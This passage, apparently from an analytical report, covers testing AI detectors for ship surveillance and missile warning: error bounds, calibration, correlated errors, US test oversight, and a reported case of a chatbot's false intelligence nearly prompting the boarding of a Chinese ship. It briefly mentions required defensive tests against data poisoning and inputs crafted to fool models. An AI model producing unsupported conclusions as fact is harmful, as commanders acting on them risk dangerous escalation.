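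A missed attack would also be catastrophic, but US submarines at sea could probably retaliate even after an attack that came without warning, which is a reason to demand very strong evidence before the last step in the warning chain. Planners who doubt that leaders or their communications would survive a first strike have more reason to fear a late warning, and they may accept weaker evidence. Arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much harm each error would do. The arithmetic does show that using a single threshold for the whole warning chain would be a mistake, and that thresholds should not be left at a supplier's default setting.

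### What a perfect test record proves

Suppose a warning system detects 60 launches in a row. A system that misses one launch in 50 would have about a 30% chance of detecting all 60, so the perfect record does not show that misses are very rare.

If a system misses each launch with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of missing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can ask how large p could be before a perfect record became very unlikely, say 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

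upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate after 60 launches without a miss: 3/60, or 5%. The 95% describes the method. If the true miss rate were above 5%, the system would detect all 60 launches less than one time in 20.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 5% | About 60 |
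| Misses fewer than 1% | About 300 |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A single miss makes the test longer. To support the 5% claim after one failure, testers need more than 90 launches instead of 60.

Test launches are also often not independent. Suppose the 60 launches were ten each of six missile types, and the system either recognises a type every time or never does. The test then amounts to six trials, and even if all six succeed, the system could still miss up to 39% of missile types. The ship detectors with published scores are easier to test because developers can gather thousands of examples, but rare vessels present the same problem. A detector that correctly names all 20 examples of an unusual warship may still be wrong up to about 14% of the time.

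The evidence about false warnings depends on how long the system is observed. If false warnings come at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). If none occur in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on λ is about 3/T. Showing with 95% confidence that a system averages fewer than one false warning in ten years therefore takes about 30 years of operation in representative conditions without a false warning.

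Combining test time from several satellites does not shorten the testing needed to show that the whole system rarely gives false warnings. If six satellites each run for five years without a false warning, they provide 30 satellite-years of data, which puts the upper limit on each satellite's rate at about one false warning in ten years. But the command receives warnings from all six, so the upper limit for the whole system is six times higher, or about 0.6 a year. Testers would get the same limit by watching the whole system for five years.

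Engineers may know much more about a system than its test record shows, because they have tested its parts, studied how it could fail and corrected the faults they found. This knowledge is a strong reason to trust a simple rule, such as one that compares two counts of missiles, because an engineer can inspect every case the rule covers. It is a weaker reason to trust a neural network, which has no readable list of the conditions that would make it raise an alert.

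### Replay, simulation and silent running

Testers cannot run a 30-year trial before approving software, so they use substitutes. Each substitute provides a particular kind of evidence but relies on assumptions that the test cannot check.

*Replay* feeds recorded sensor data to the new software. A year of recordings may take only days to process, and the archive contains real clouds, fires and launches. Replay relies on the assumptions that today's sensors and surroundings resemble those in the recordings and that the archive is complete. If the old system saved only the data around its own alerts, replay cannot reveal a missile or ship that the old system missed.

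*Simulation* covers events that nobody has recorded, and the Department of Defense manual requires test plans to include it for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Suppose a model detects 3,000 simulated mass attacks without a miss. By the rule of three, its miss rate is below 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the jamming that an enemy would use, another million runs would not show how the model performs under jamming. Testers can check part of the simulator by recreating launches that were recorded. If the model gives the simulated version much higher scores than the real one, the simulator makes the task too easy.

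In *silent running*, the new software receives live data alongside the existing system, but the crew acts only on the existing system. This is the best of the three methods for measuring false alarms in current conditions, but even after two years without a false warning, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 a year. An attack is unlikely to occur during the trial, so the trial shows little about how often the software would miss one. If reviewers examine only the cases where the two systems disagree, they will also overlook whatever both miss. A model meant to direct sensors is harder to test this way, because the sensors keep following the old instructions and never collect the data that the model would have requested.

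None of these methods alone shows how well a mission would go. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studied Pentagon testing of AI and autonomous systems, warned that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a detector may find more ships without helping a patrol intercept more of them.

### Checking what a stated confidence means

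To check calibration, testers group past alerts by stated confidence and count how many in each group were correct. If 200 alerts each had a stated confidence of 80%, about 160 should have been correct. The count would usually fall between 149 and 171 by chance, so a count of 120 would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. In the invented case, 10 of the 10,000 contacts are threats, so a program that gave every contact a 0.1% chance of being a threat would be perfectly calibrated. But it would not help anyone find the threats, because it would score them the same as every other contact.

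Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a ship detector on image patches, half of which contain ships, as in Vinge and colleagues' test. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Since the odds were 1 to 1 before the detector examined the image, the evidence in the image must have multiplied them by four. On open water, where perhaps one patch in 1,000 contains a ship, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 4 to 999. The true chance of a ship is then about 0.4%, although the screen still shows 80%. Developers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but in wartime they may have to guess it.

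Testers need more alerts to check higher scores. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 alerts marked 99.9%, all of them correct, to show that such alerts are wrong less than one time in 1,000. No missile-warning system has produced thousands of attack warnings with known outcomes, so testers cannot use past warnings to confirm a score like the Greenland radar's 99.9% in 1960.

### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

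All the bounds above assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. At sea, a new season, port or radar setting may have a similar effect. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires an independent test set that includes examples unlike those in training. It also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate.

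Crews notice some changes easily. If rough weather raised the false alarm rate in the invented case from 5% to 10%, the detector would produce about 1,000 false alerts instead of 500, and the crew would soon complain.

A fall in recall is much harder to see. If recall dropped from 95% to about 48%, the detector would miss five more threats, but the number of alerts would fall only from 509 to 504. Normal variation of 40 or so in either direction would hide the difference. Checking a random sample of the contacts that raised no alert would not help much, because with recall at its original level, a sample of 100 would contain a missed threat only about one time in 190.

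Testing with known targets is a better check. A coastguard can send out its own small boats with their transmitters off and count how many the detector finds. A missile-warning unit can use announced tests and space launches in the same way. This method measures recall only for the kinds of boats and rockets that someone provides or announces.

Deception breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because an enemy chooses the conditions. A detector that fails in 1% of randomly chosen cases may fail every time against an enemy who has learned what those cases have in common. Testers cannot estimate that risk from random trials, however many they run. They need people with time and knowledge similar to an enemy's to try to defeat the system, and a record of what those people tried. When testers assess a system's ability to survive attack, the manual requires them to try corrupting the data a model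 learns from, presenting inputs designed to fool the model, and probing it to learn how it behaves.

Combining different types of sensors makes deception harder because an enemy must fool them all at once. Keeping the details of known failures secret also helps, but it lets fewer outsiders check the results.

### Updates, and the Navy's mine-hunting contract

An update can change which errors a model makes even if its overall score improves. Suppose the old version of a ship detector finds 950 of 1,000 recorded ships and the new version finds 955. The new version may have found 30 ships that the old one missed and missed 25 that the old one found. If all 25 were small wooden boats, a coastguard looking for smugglers would be worse off. Testers should therefore compare the two versions ship by ship and examine every ship that only the old version found.

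Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model, because training is partly random. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for this, to track versions of the model and data, and to assess any loss in performance when engineers compress a model to fit other hardware. Goudemant and colleagues' ship detector lost eight percentage points of recall in such a conversion. The manual also requires programmes to set criteria in advance for further testing after a system enters service. Strictly, testers must restart the rule-of-three count for each new version, unless they can show that the change could not affect the result.

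The US Navy's search for sea mines shows how quickly model updates may come. In late April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The contract expands the company's role in Project AMMO, which aims to make underwater mine detection faster and more accurate. A year earlier, the project had received $16.5 million to develop, deploy and retrain models for underwater drones, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

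The drones' detection models analyze data such as sonar and camera images. According to Tom's Hardware, Domino's software is meant to monitor those models in the field so that operators can identify failures and send out corrections without waiting for a laboratory to train a new model. Domino's chief operating officer gave the example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that the Navy then needs in the Strait of Hormuz, where the mines are Iranian and the water and seabed are also different.

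Domino Data Lab says its automation has cut the time to update a model from six months to a few days. If that is right, the Navy can respond to a new mine much sooner. But a month-long test could finish after a newer version has replaced the one being tested. A practical arrangement would be to test every update automatically on a set of recorded cases and require a full trial when a mine type, sensor or sea area changes. The manual supports the automated testing, since it tells testers to automate as much as possible.

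Monitoring software can detect that seabed images no longer resemble the training data or that the model's scores have shifted, but it cannot detect that a drone has missed a mine unless a diver, another vehicle or an explosion reveals it. The Navy could measure recall directly by laying dummy mines at recorded positions. Public accounts of the contract give no recall or false alarm rate, so they do not show whether faster updates have led to fewer missed mines.

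### US test rules and the office that oversees them

*DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers AI in the missile defence system as well as ordinary purchases, and focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as most ship detectors. It excludes generative AI, including chatbots, because methods for testing it are not yet mature. A warning product could therefore contain a detector that the manual covers and a report-writing chatbot that it does not.

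The manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust it with the second. They share the third with testers, so that both can evaluate the finished model in the same way. Only testers have access to the fourth, which must not contain any examples from the other three. This prevents developers from adjusting a model, perhaps unintentionally, until it passes a test they already know. The manual lets each programme define the performance it requires. It tells programmes to report accuracy, precision and recall, but does not mention calibration as one of the measures.

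The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* that in May 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software to run repeatable tests of AI products from any supplier against government criteria. GAO reports that the Pentagon also plans to revise its general weapon testing policies by the end of 2026.

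The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently. The office must approve any departure from the manual by a programme on its oversight list. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued in his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that redundant work in the office was hindering the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

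GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The staff lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They also had less secure workspace, which matters for missile warning because much of its data is secret.

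The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. GAO reports that staffing in the two fields closest to ship detection and missile warning fell sharply and then partly recovered. Civilian posts for naval warfare fell from 15 to 6 and then rose to 8 by January 2026. Posts for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9.

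Congress responded in the defence act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Amy Henninger became its director in March 2026, and by June the office was analysing its workload and staffing needs. On 30 July she restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual test reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of US weaknesses.

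In a letter of 12 August published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon to restore its public weapons testing reports and reverse the cuts. They noted that the law requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of the reports online. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense named Golden Dome as a programme that needs more oversight.

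The Pentagon's concern about adversaries is a reasonable ground for withholding a list of exact weaknesses, since deception works best against known ones. It is a less convincing reason to withhold whole reports that the government had already judged safe to publish and that anyone could have copied for years. The cuts leave fewer independent specialists to ask for the evidence that the manual requires, though they do not show that any particular AI system is unreliable.

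### What a validation file should contain

A validation file collects the evidence officials use to approve a system for a particular use. In the table, "guidance" marks general requirements from *DoD Manual 5000.101*, and "arithmetic" marks conclusions from the calculations above. The examples for each task are suggestions, not official requirements.

| Evidence | Ship detection | Missile warning | Basis |
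|---|---|---|---|
| Test data withheld from developers | Coasts, seasons and vessel types absent from training | Recorded launches and past false alarms, including one missile type absent from training | Guidance |
| Precision and recall, with the counts behind them | Separate results for small boats, inshore waters and rough seas | Separate results for each missile type | Guidance for the measures; arithmetic for the counts |
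| Expected workload | Base rate in the patrol area and false alerts per day | False warnings per year and the number of years observed | Arithmetic |
| Upper bounds on error | 3/n for any vessel type with no misses | 3/n for each missile type with no misses, and 3/T for false warnings if there were none | Arithmetic |
| Reasons for the threshold | Cost of a wasted flight, cost of a missed threat, time for another image | A separate threshold for each stage of the response | Arithmetic |
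| Calibration | Results for each confidence level at the local base rate | Results for ordinary launches, and a warning that experience cannot confirm the highest attack scores | Arithmetic |
| Simulations and checks on their realism | Disguised boats and rare vessels | Mass attacks, jamming and damaged satellites | Guidance |
| Attempts to deceive the system | False identities and altered appearance | False signals and corrupted data | Guidance |
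| Description of the model and its data | Sensors, waters and label sources, with version numbers | Sensors, missile types and share of simulated data, with version numbers | Guidance |
| Monitoring, retest criteria and a way back to the old version | Regular trials with the operator's own boats | Checks against announced launches | Guidance |

The manual also requires a plan for testing the crew and the machine together, whose results belong in the same file.

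No one can measure a missile-warning system's recall for a mass nuclear attack, because no such attack has occurred. The system's file should leave that entry blank and give the simulated result separately, with the simulator's assumptions beside it, so that an official who later reads "99.9% of attacks detected" knows the attacks were simulated.

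## What happens when several AI services feed one decision

A validation file covers one system, but a commander may see the combined output of several. For example, one service may find a ship, another identify it and a third recommend what to do. Extra services can reduce errors if they make different mistakes. But if they rely on the same data, or if one repeats another's result, they can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. The US Air Force has reported that AI tools made work much faster in trials. In spring 2026, however, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false claim about its cargo.

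### What a commander needs to know

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published the standard account of situation awareness in 1995. Her account has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A watch officer might notice that a ship has stopped broadcasting, realise that it is heading for an undersea cable, and expect it to arrive in 40 minutes. A mistake at one level usually spreads to the next. If the officer has identified the wrong ship, the forecast will be wrong too.

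When software supplies parts of the picture, the officer also needs to know where each part came from and how certain it is. Operational awareness adds this knowledge to Endsley's three levels. For example, two officers may each see the label "fishing vessel", but only the first knows where the label came from and can judge whether it is good enough to act on. The first officer's label comes from a clear photograph taken an hour ago, while a program estimated the second officer's label from the ship's length.

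### Joined systems at sea

The Navy's Maritime Operations Centers are its main command posts for operations, and they collect information from many sources. Vice Admiral Vernazza plans for AI to anticipate an adversary's actions, which is Endsley's third level, and to recommend responses, which is part of the decision that follows. Taylor reports that the Navy also planned to start a master's programme in applied AI at the Naval Postgraduate School in June 2026. Vernazza described improvements in ships' training and readiness, which do not show how accurate the AI is.

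Commercial suppliers are also combining their tools. Vantor, a satellite imaging company, has connected its Sentry monitoring system to Windward's Maritime AI platform, which analyses ships' behaviour. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Windward, Vantor Integrate Capabilities to Advance Persistent Maritime Intelligence*, Sentry directs cameras and radar satellites at a contact, so the system can move from detection to confirmation without an analyst. Software also builds a "fingerprint" of the ship from images, meant to identify it again after its crew has switched off AIS. Users see the detections, identities and behaviour in one picture. The article's description comes from the companies and includes no error rates.

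The automatic second look is an advantage because radar and cameras fail in different conditions. The fingerprint is riskier, because if it attaches the wrong identity to a ship, the behaviour analysis will use the wrong ship's history. Castro Traba and colleagues' satellite test showed how easily software can confuse ships of similar size, although Vantor's system may do much better.

The companies also say that joining the systems reduces the need for analysts to compare AIS, radio signals and images by hand. This should save hours of work. But an analyst comparing them by hand can notice when two sources conflict, so the joined system needs another way to reveal conflicts.

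### The Air Force's trials

In May 2026, the US Air Force held its first Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) in Las Vegas with Space Force personnel, according to DefenseScoop. The two-week experiment combined software from three earlier trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

Siegel reports that six companies and a military team built the MASH tools. The tools had to help planners decide what to do about a target, recommend and rank ways of doing it, and turn these into battle plans that listed any extra resources required. Personnel looked for flaws in the software's logic while the developers sat behind them and made changes.

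The published results are mostly about speed. After the first DASH, which included US and Canadian personnel, its leader said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported initial results from the second, held in August 2025, in which machines made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone.

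Siegel reports that teams in MASH completed five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, or about ten minutes each. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the crews had two weeks to learn the tools. According to ExecutiveGov, Colonel Ohlund, who directed the programme, said early trends showed significantly faster decisions, but the data analysis was still ongoing.

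It is less clear whether commanders could have used the options. The U.S. Air Force's official account of the second DASH, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, claims better accuracy in its title. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that both the number and quality of the proposed plans rose remarkably in the second week. Both claims come from the organisations running the trials. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, claims that AI tools produced better options than experienced officers, with fewer errors. The most useful figure would be the share of options that independent officers judged workable without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed them.

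The share of workable options matters because someone has to sort through the list. In an invented example, people propose three options, two of them workable, and software proposes 90, half of them workable. The software has found far more workable options, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on each of the 90 would need half an hour to review them. If the software ranks the list well, the officer may need to read only the first few, and the ranking's quality then matters more than the number of options.

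MASH's three functions also run in sequence, so an early mistake can carry through to the final plan. If three steps are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no later corrections, all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Services can check one another only if they answer the same question separately.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Consider two invented services that examine the same contacts and each wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the second is wrong on 1% of the contacts that the first got wrong, so both are wrong on 0.01% of harmless contacts. If the errors are correlated,

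chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each service and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. With p at 0.01 and ρ at 0.3, the chance is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%. The two services are then wrong together some thirty times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 31% of the time instead of 1%.

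The effect on a decision depends on how the user combines the two answers. The table assumes that each service also misses 10% of real threats and that their misses have the same correlation as their false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts per 10,000 harmless contacts, independent errors | The same, correlation of 0.3 | Threats found out of 100, independent errors | The same, correlation of 0.3 |
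|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service alone | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Both must agree | 1 | 31 | 81 | 84 |
| Either is enough | 199 | 169 | 99 | 96 |

Requiring both services to agree reduces false alerts but misses more threats, so it suits a costly or dangerous step such as boarding a ship. Accepting an alert from either service has the opposite effect, so it suits a cheap step such as ordering another image. When the services' errors are correlated, each rule loses some of its main benefit. Requiring agreement then produces 31 false alerts instead of one, and accepting either alert misses four threats in 100 instead of one.

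Correlation between the two services' errors also affects how far an officer should trust an alert that both raise, but the screen would look the same whether or not the errors were correlated. If one contact in 1,000 is a real threat, an alert from one service is correct about 8% of the time. An alert from both is correct about 89% of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 21% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

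Testing the services separately cannot reveal how correlated their errors are. Testers have to run both on the same contacts and count how often they fail together. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 independent harmless contacts with no joint error to show with 95% confidence that joint errors affect fewer than 0.01% of such contacts.

Similar arithmetic applies when software fuses measurements. If n services estimate a ship's position and their errors have the same typical size and the same correlation with one another,

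typical error of the average = typical error of one × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

Suppose each service's estimate of a ship's position has a typical error of 400 metres. Averaging ten estimates would reduce this to about 126 metres if the errors were independent, but only to about 243 metres if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of services could not bring the error below 219 metres. Fusion software that wrongly assumes independence will draw too small a circle around the ship, so a patrol may search too small an area.

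### How services come to share mistakes

Different companies' services may use the same satellite image or AIS feed. If a ship broadcasts a false position, every service that relies on AIS may repeat it. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds enter the Maven Smart System, the AI platform at the centre of US military operations. Some of those feeds may carry the same observations.

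Services may also share a model. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". According to a summary by Head Topics, *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, the essay also predicts that the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and other agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models. Several agencies could then agree because their software has the same flaw. Using different models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because companies often train models on overlapping data.

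Even services with nothing in common may fail in the same conditions. In an invented example, two unrelated detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless contacts in calm seas and 9.1% in rough seas. If one in ten harmless contacts is in rough seas, each detector has an overall error rate of 1%. Because their errors cluster in rough seas, both are wrong on about 0.083% of harmless contacts, about eight times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. The services would therefore agree on false alerts most often in rough seas, when the officer most needs a second opinion.

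Counting one source twice does even more damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ship is smuggling weapons, and then an informant reports that it is. Such a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or a chance of about 9%. A database then copies the report, and a chatbot reads both versions. If the chatbot treats them as separate reports, the chance appears to be about 50%. A second copy would raise it to about 91%, although nobody has learned anything new.

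Asking the same chatbot again has a similar weakness. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Princeton researchers found in February 2026 that a popular chatbot's usual responses affected people much as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An analyst who asks a chatbot about a suspicion may therefore become more certain without gaining any evidence.

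### Scores, times and summaries

Services may use the same number to mean different things. One program's 80% may be a calibrated probability that a mark is a ship, while another's may measure how closely the mark resembles ships in its training images. A chatbot may write "highly likely" without calculating any probability. Averaging these would produce a number with no clear meaning unless developers first calibrated every score to give the probability of the same event.

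Software can lose information when it combines scores, even if they are comparable. Assessments of 95%, 80%, 60% and 20% average about 64%, and so do four assessments of 64%. In the first case, someone should ask why the lowest differs so much from the rest. Head Topics describes Yarhi-Milo's example of a May 2011 meeting, where President Obama's advisers gave different assessments of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. An AI system might have combined their views into a single figure of 63.7%, which would have looked more precise but hidden what they disagreed about.

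Old data causes other errors. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour. If a display combines a current AIS position with a three-hour-old radar image, it may show one moving ship as two, or attach the name of one ship to another. Knowing when the display last updated is not enough to prevent this, because the sensor may have made the observation much earlier.

The strike on the school in Minab, which Agahi cites as a warning about AI-generated assessments, may have resulted from old data. CNN's sources said US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to Military Times. Investigators also found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that some systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands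 of targets*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blamed people for the strike. These accounts suggest that AI may not have caused the error. They also show why connecting systems could help, provided that corrections and warnings are passed on with the data.

Summaries can remove doubt one step at a time. In an invented example, an analyst writes that a crate "might contain machine parts with a possible military use, but the label is hard to read". This becomes "possible military parts" in a first summary, "military parts" in a second, and "weapons shipment" in a briefing. Each change is small, but the final claim is much stronger than the evidence. A commander who sees only the briefing cannot know that the label was hard to read.

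### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The report began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear weapons components. The analyst did not detect the error, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

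The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned start of the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

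The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it put the claim in a format that, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. A reader could reasonably have assumed that an analyst had compared the manifest with the intercepts and found they agreed.

The whole account comes from unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, while two said armed personnel were preparing to board it and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but that last claim is one person's judgement of what might have followed. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded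 to CNN's questions. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN's reporting and so do not confirm it.

CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference between the two may be small.

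The retellings also differ on how the secret intelligence reached the chatbot. In Israel National News's version, the chatbot combined the public information with intelligence held by the government. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of information. The analyst may never have read the intercepts if the chatbot retrieved them itself, but an analyst who supplied them already had the evidence needed to check the conclusion.

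One source said similar chatbot errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but did not say how many, so the case does not show how common they are. Some longer-serving officials said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Sources told CNN that the military has no common standard for checking AI-generated intelligence.

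Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* reports that Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded to the case by calling for the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. That advice is incomplete, because the chatbot already had several sources. Someone had to check whether each one separately supported the claim about nuclear components.

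### What a combined display should preserve

A combined display should let an officer trace each conclusion back to the original observations. The table lists suggested information to keep, using an invented unmatched vessel as an example.

| Information | Example | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Two services detected the vessel, both from the same radar image | Counting one observation as two |
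| Time | Radar image at 02:00, nearest AIS report at 01:10, display updated at 04:30 | Sending a patrol to an old position |
| Model version | Detector version 4.2, not yet tested on wooden boats | Relying on test results from another version |
| Disagreement | One service estimates a fishing vessel, the other a small tanker | Hiding a conflict behind one label or an average |
| Missing data | Cloud blocked the camera, and no radio-detection satellite has passed since midnight | Treating "not observed" as "nothing there" |

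Reports have to record the source of each claim separately. In the Chinese ship case, a source list at the end of the report might have included the manifest and the intercepts, which would have made the conclusion look stronger. The record for the phrase "nuclear weapons components" should have shown that it came from the chatbot's answer. It should also have linked to the exact line of the manifest or the intercept behind that answer, or stated that there was none.

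The main screen should show disagreement between services because it can reveal an error, as the conflicting missile counts did in 1980. It should also show where data is missing. A blank patch of sea may mean that a satellite image showed no ships, or that no satellite has imaged the area since yesterday.

Showing all of this at once would overwhelm a busy officer. The display could put one line beside the conclusion, such as "one radar image, two services, no confirmation from another sensor", and open the full record on a click. Software should produce that line from the stored records by fixed rules, because a chatbot writing it freely could introduce the same errors the record is meant to reveal.

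### How to test whether more services help

A convincing test would randomly assign crews to three groups, all working on the same invented scenarios for the same length of time. The first group would use its ordinary tools, the second would also have the best single AI service, and the third would have all the services combined. The comparison between the second and third groups matters most, because a gain over ordinary tools might come entirely from one good service.

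The scenarios should include cases where the services agree and are right, cases where they conflict, and cases where they all repeat the same false report. In others, one input should be several hours old or one service should stop working. Testers would know the right answer to each scenario and would count missed threats, false alarms and wrong decisions separately. They would also record how long each decision took, including time spent rejecting unusable options.

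Endsley developed a way to measure awareness during such exercises. Testers freeze the scenario at unexpected moments, blank the screens and ask the crew what is present, what it means and what will happen next. They could also ask where the main claim came from, how old it is and how likely it is to be true. These questions could reveal that a crew made the right decision by luck, for example while believing that one satellite image was three separate reports.

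The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose crews using the best single service make the wrong decision 20% of the time, and testers want to know whether the combined services reduce this to 15%. They would need about 900 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At the pace reported for MASH, a crew making six decisions an hour for eight hours a day would make 480 in ten days. Two crews per group would reach 900, but more would be better because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar.

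The extra services would be worth adding if the third group made fewer wrong decisions than the second in the time available, without missing more threats. Some of that improvement should remain when the services share a false source. If the third group were more confident but no more accurate, the added services would have made its operational awareness worse.

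## Whether human review catches machine errors

Most plans for military AI rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. That person may also miss a mistake or reject a correct answer. The evidence on human review comes from accidents with air defence systems in service, experiments on cadets and members of the public, and a mathematical model with invented figures. None of it measures how well serving watch officers check ship detections or missile warnings.

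### Six ways a review can fail

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| No time | An officer has 20 seconds to approve an interception but needs two minutes to compare the sensors |
| No independent evidence | An analyst checks a ship's label against a summary written by the same software |
| Too many alerts | An analyst examines the first 100 alerts of a shift properly and clicks through the other 400 |
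| Too much trust | An analyst accepts the label "fishing vessel" although the photograph shows a tanker |
| Too little trust | After a week of false alarms, an officer dismisses a correct one |
| No real authority to refuse | An officer must justify every delay to a commander but never has to justify an approval |

Each failure needs its own remedy. Training may correct misplaced trust, but it can't give an officer more time or a second sensor. Sometimes no remedy will work, and an essay in War on the Rocks argues that in such cases a person in the loop can make the result worse. It gives the example of a ship's self-defence system, which must react faster than anyone can think.

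*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Two military accidents show the harm that both biases can cause.

### Correct data and a mistaken crew, 1988

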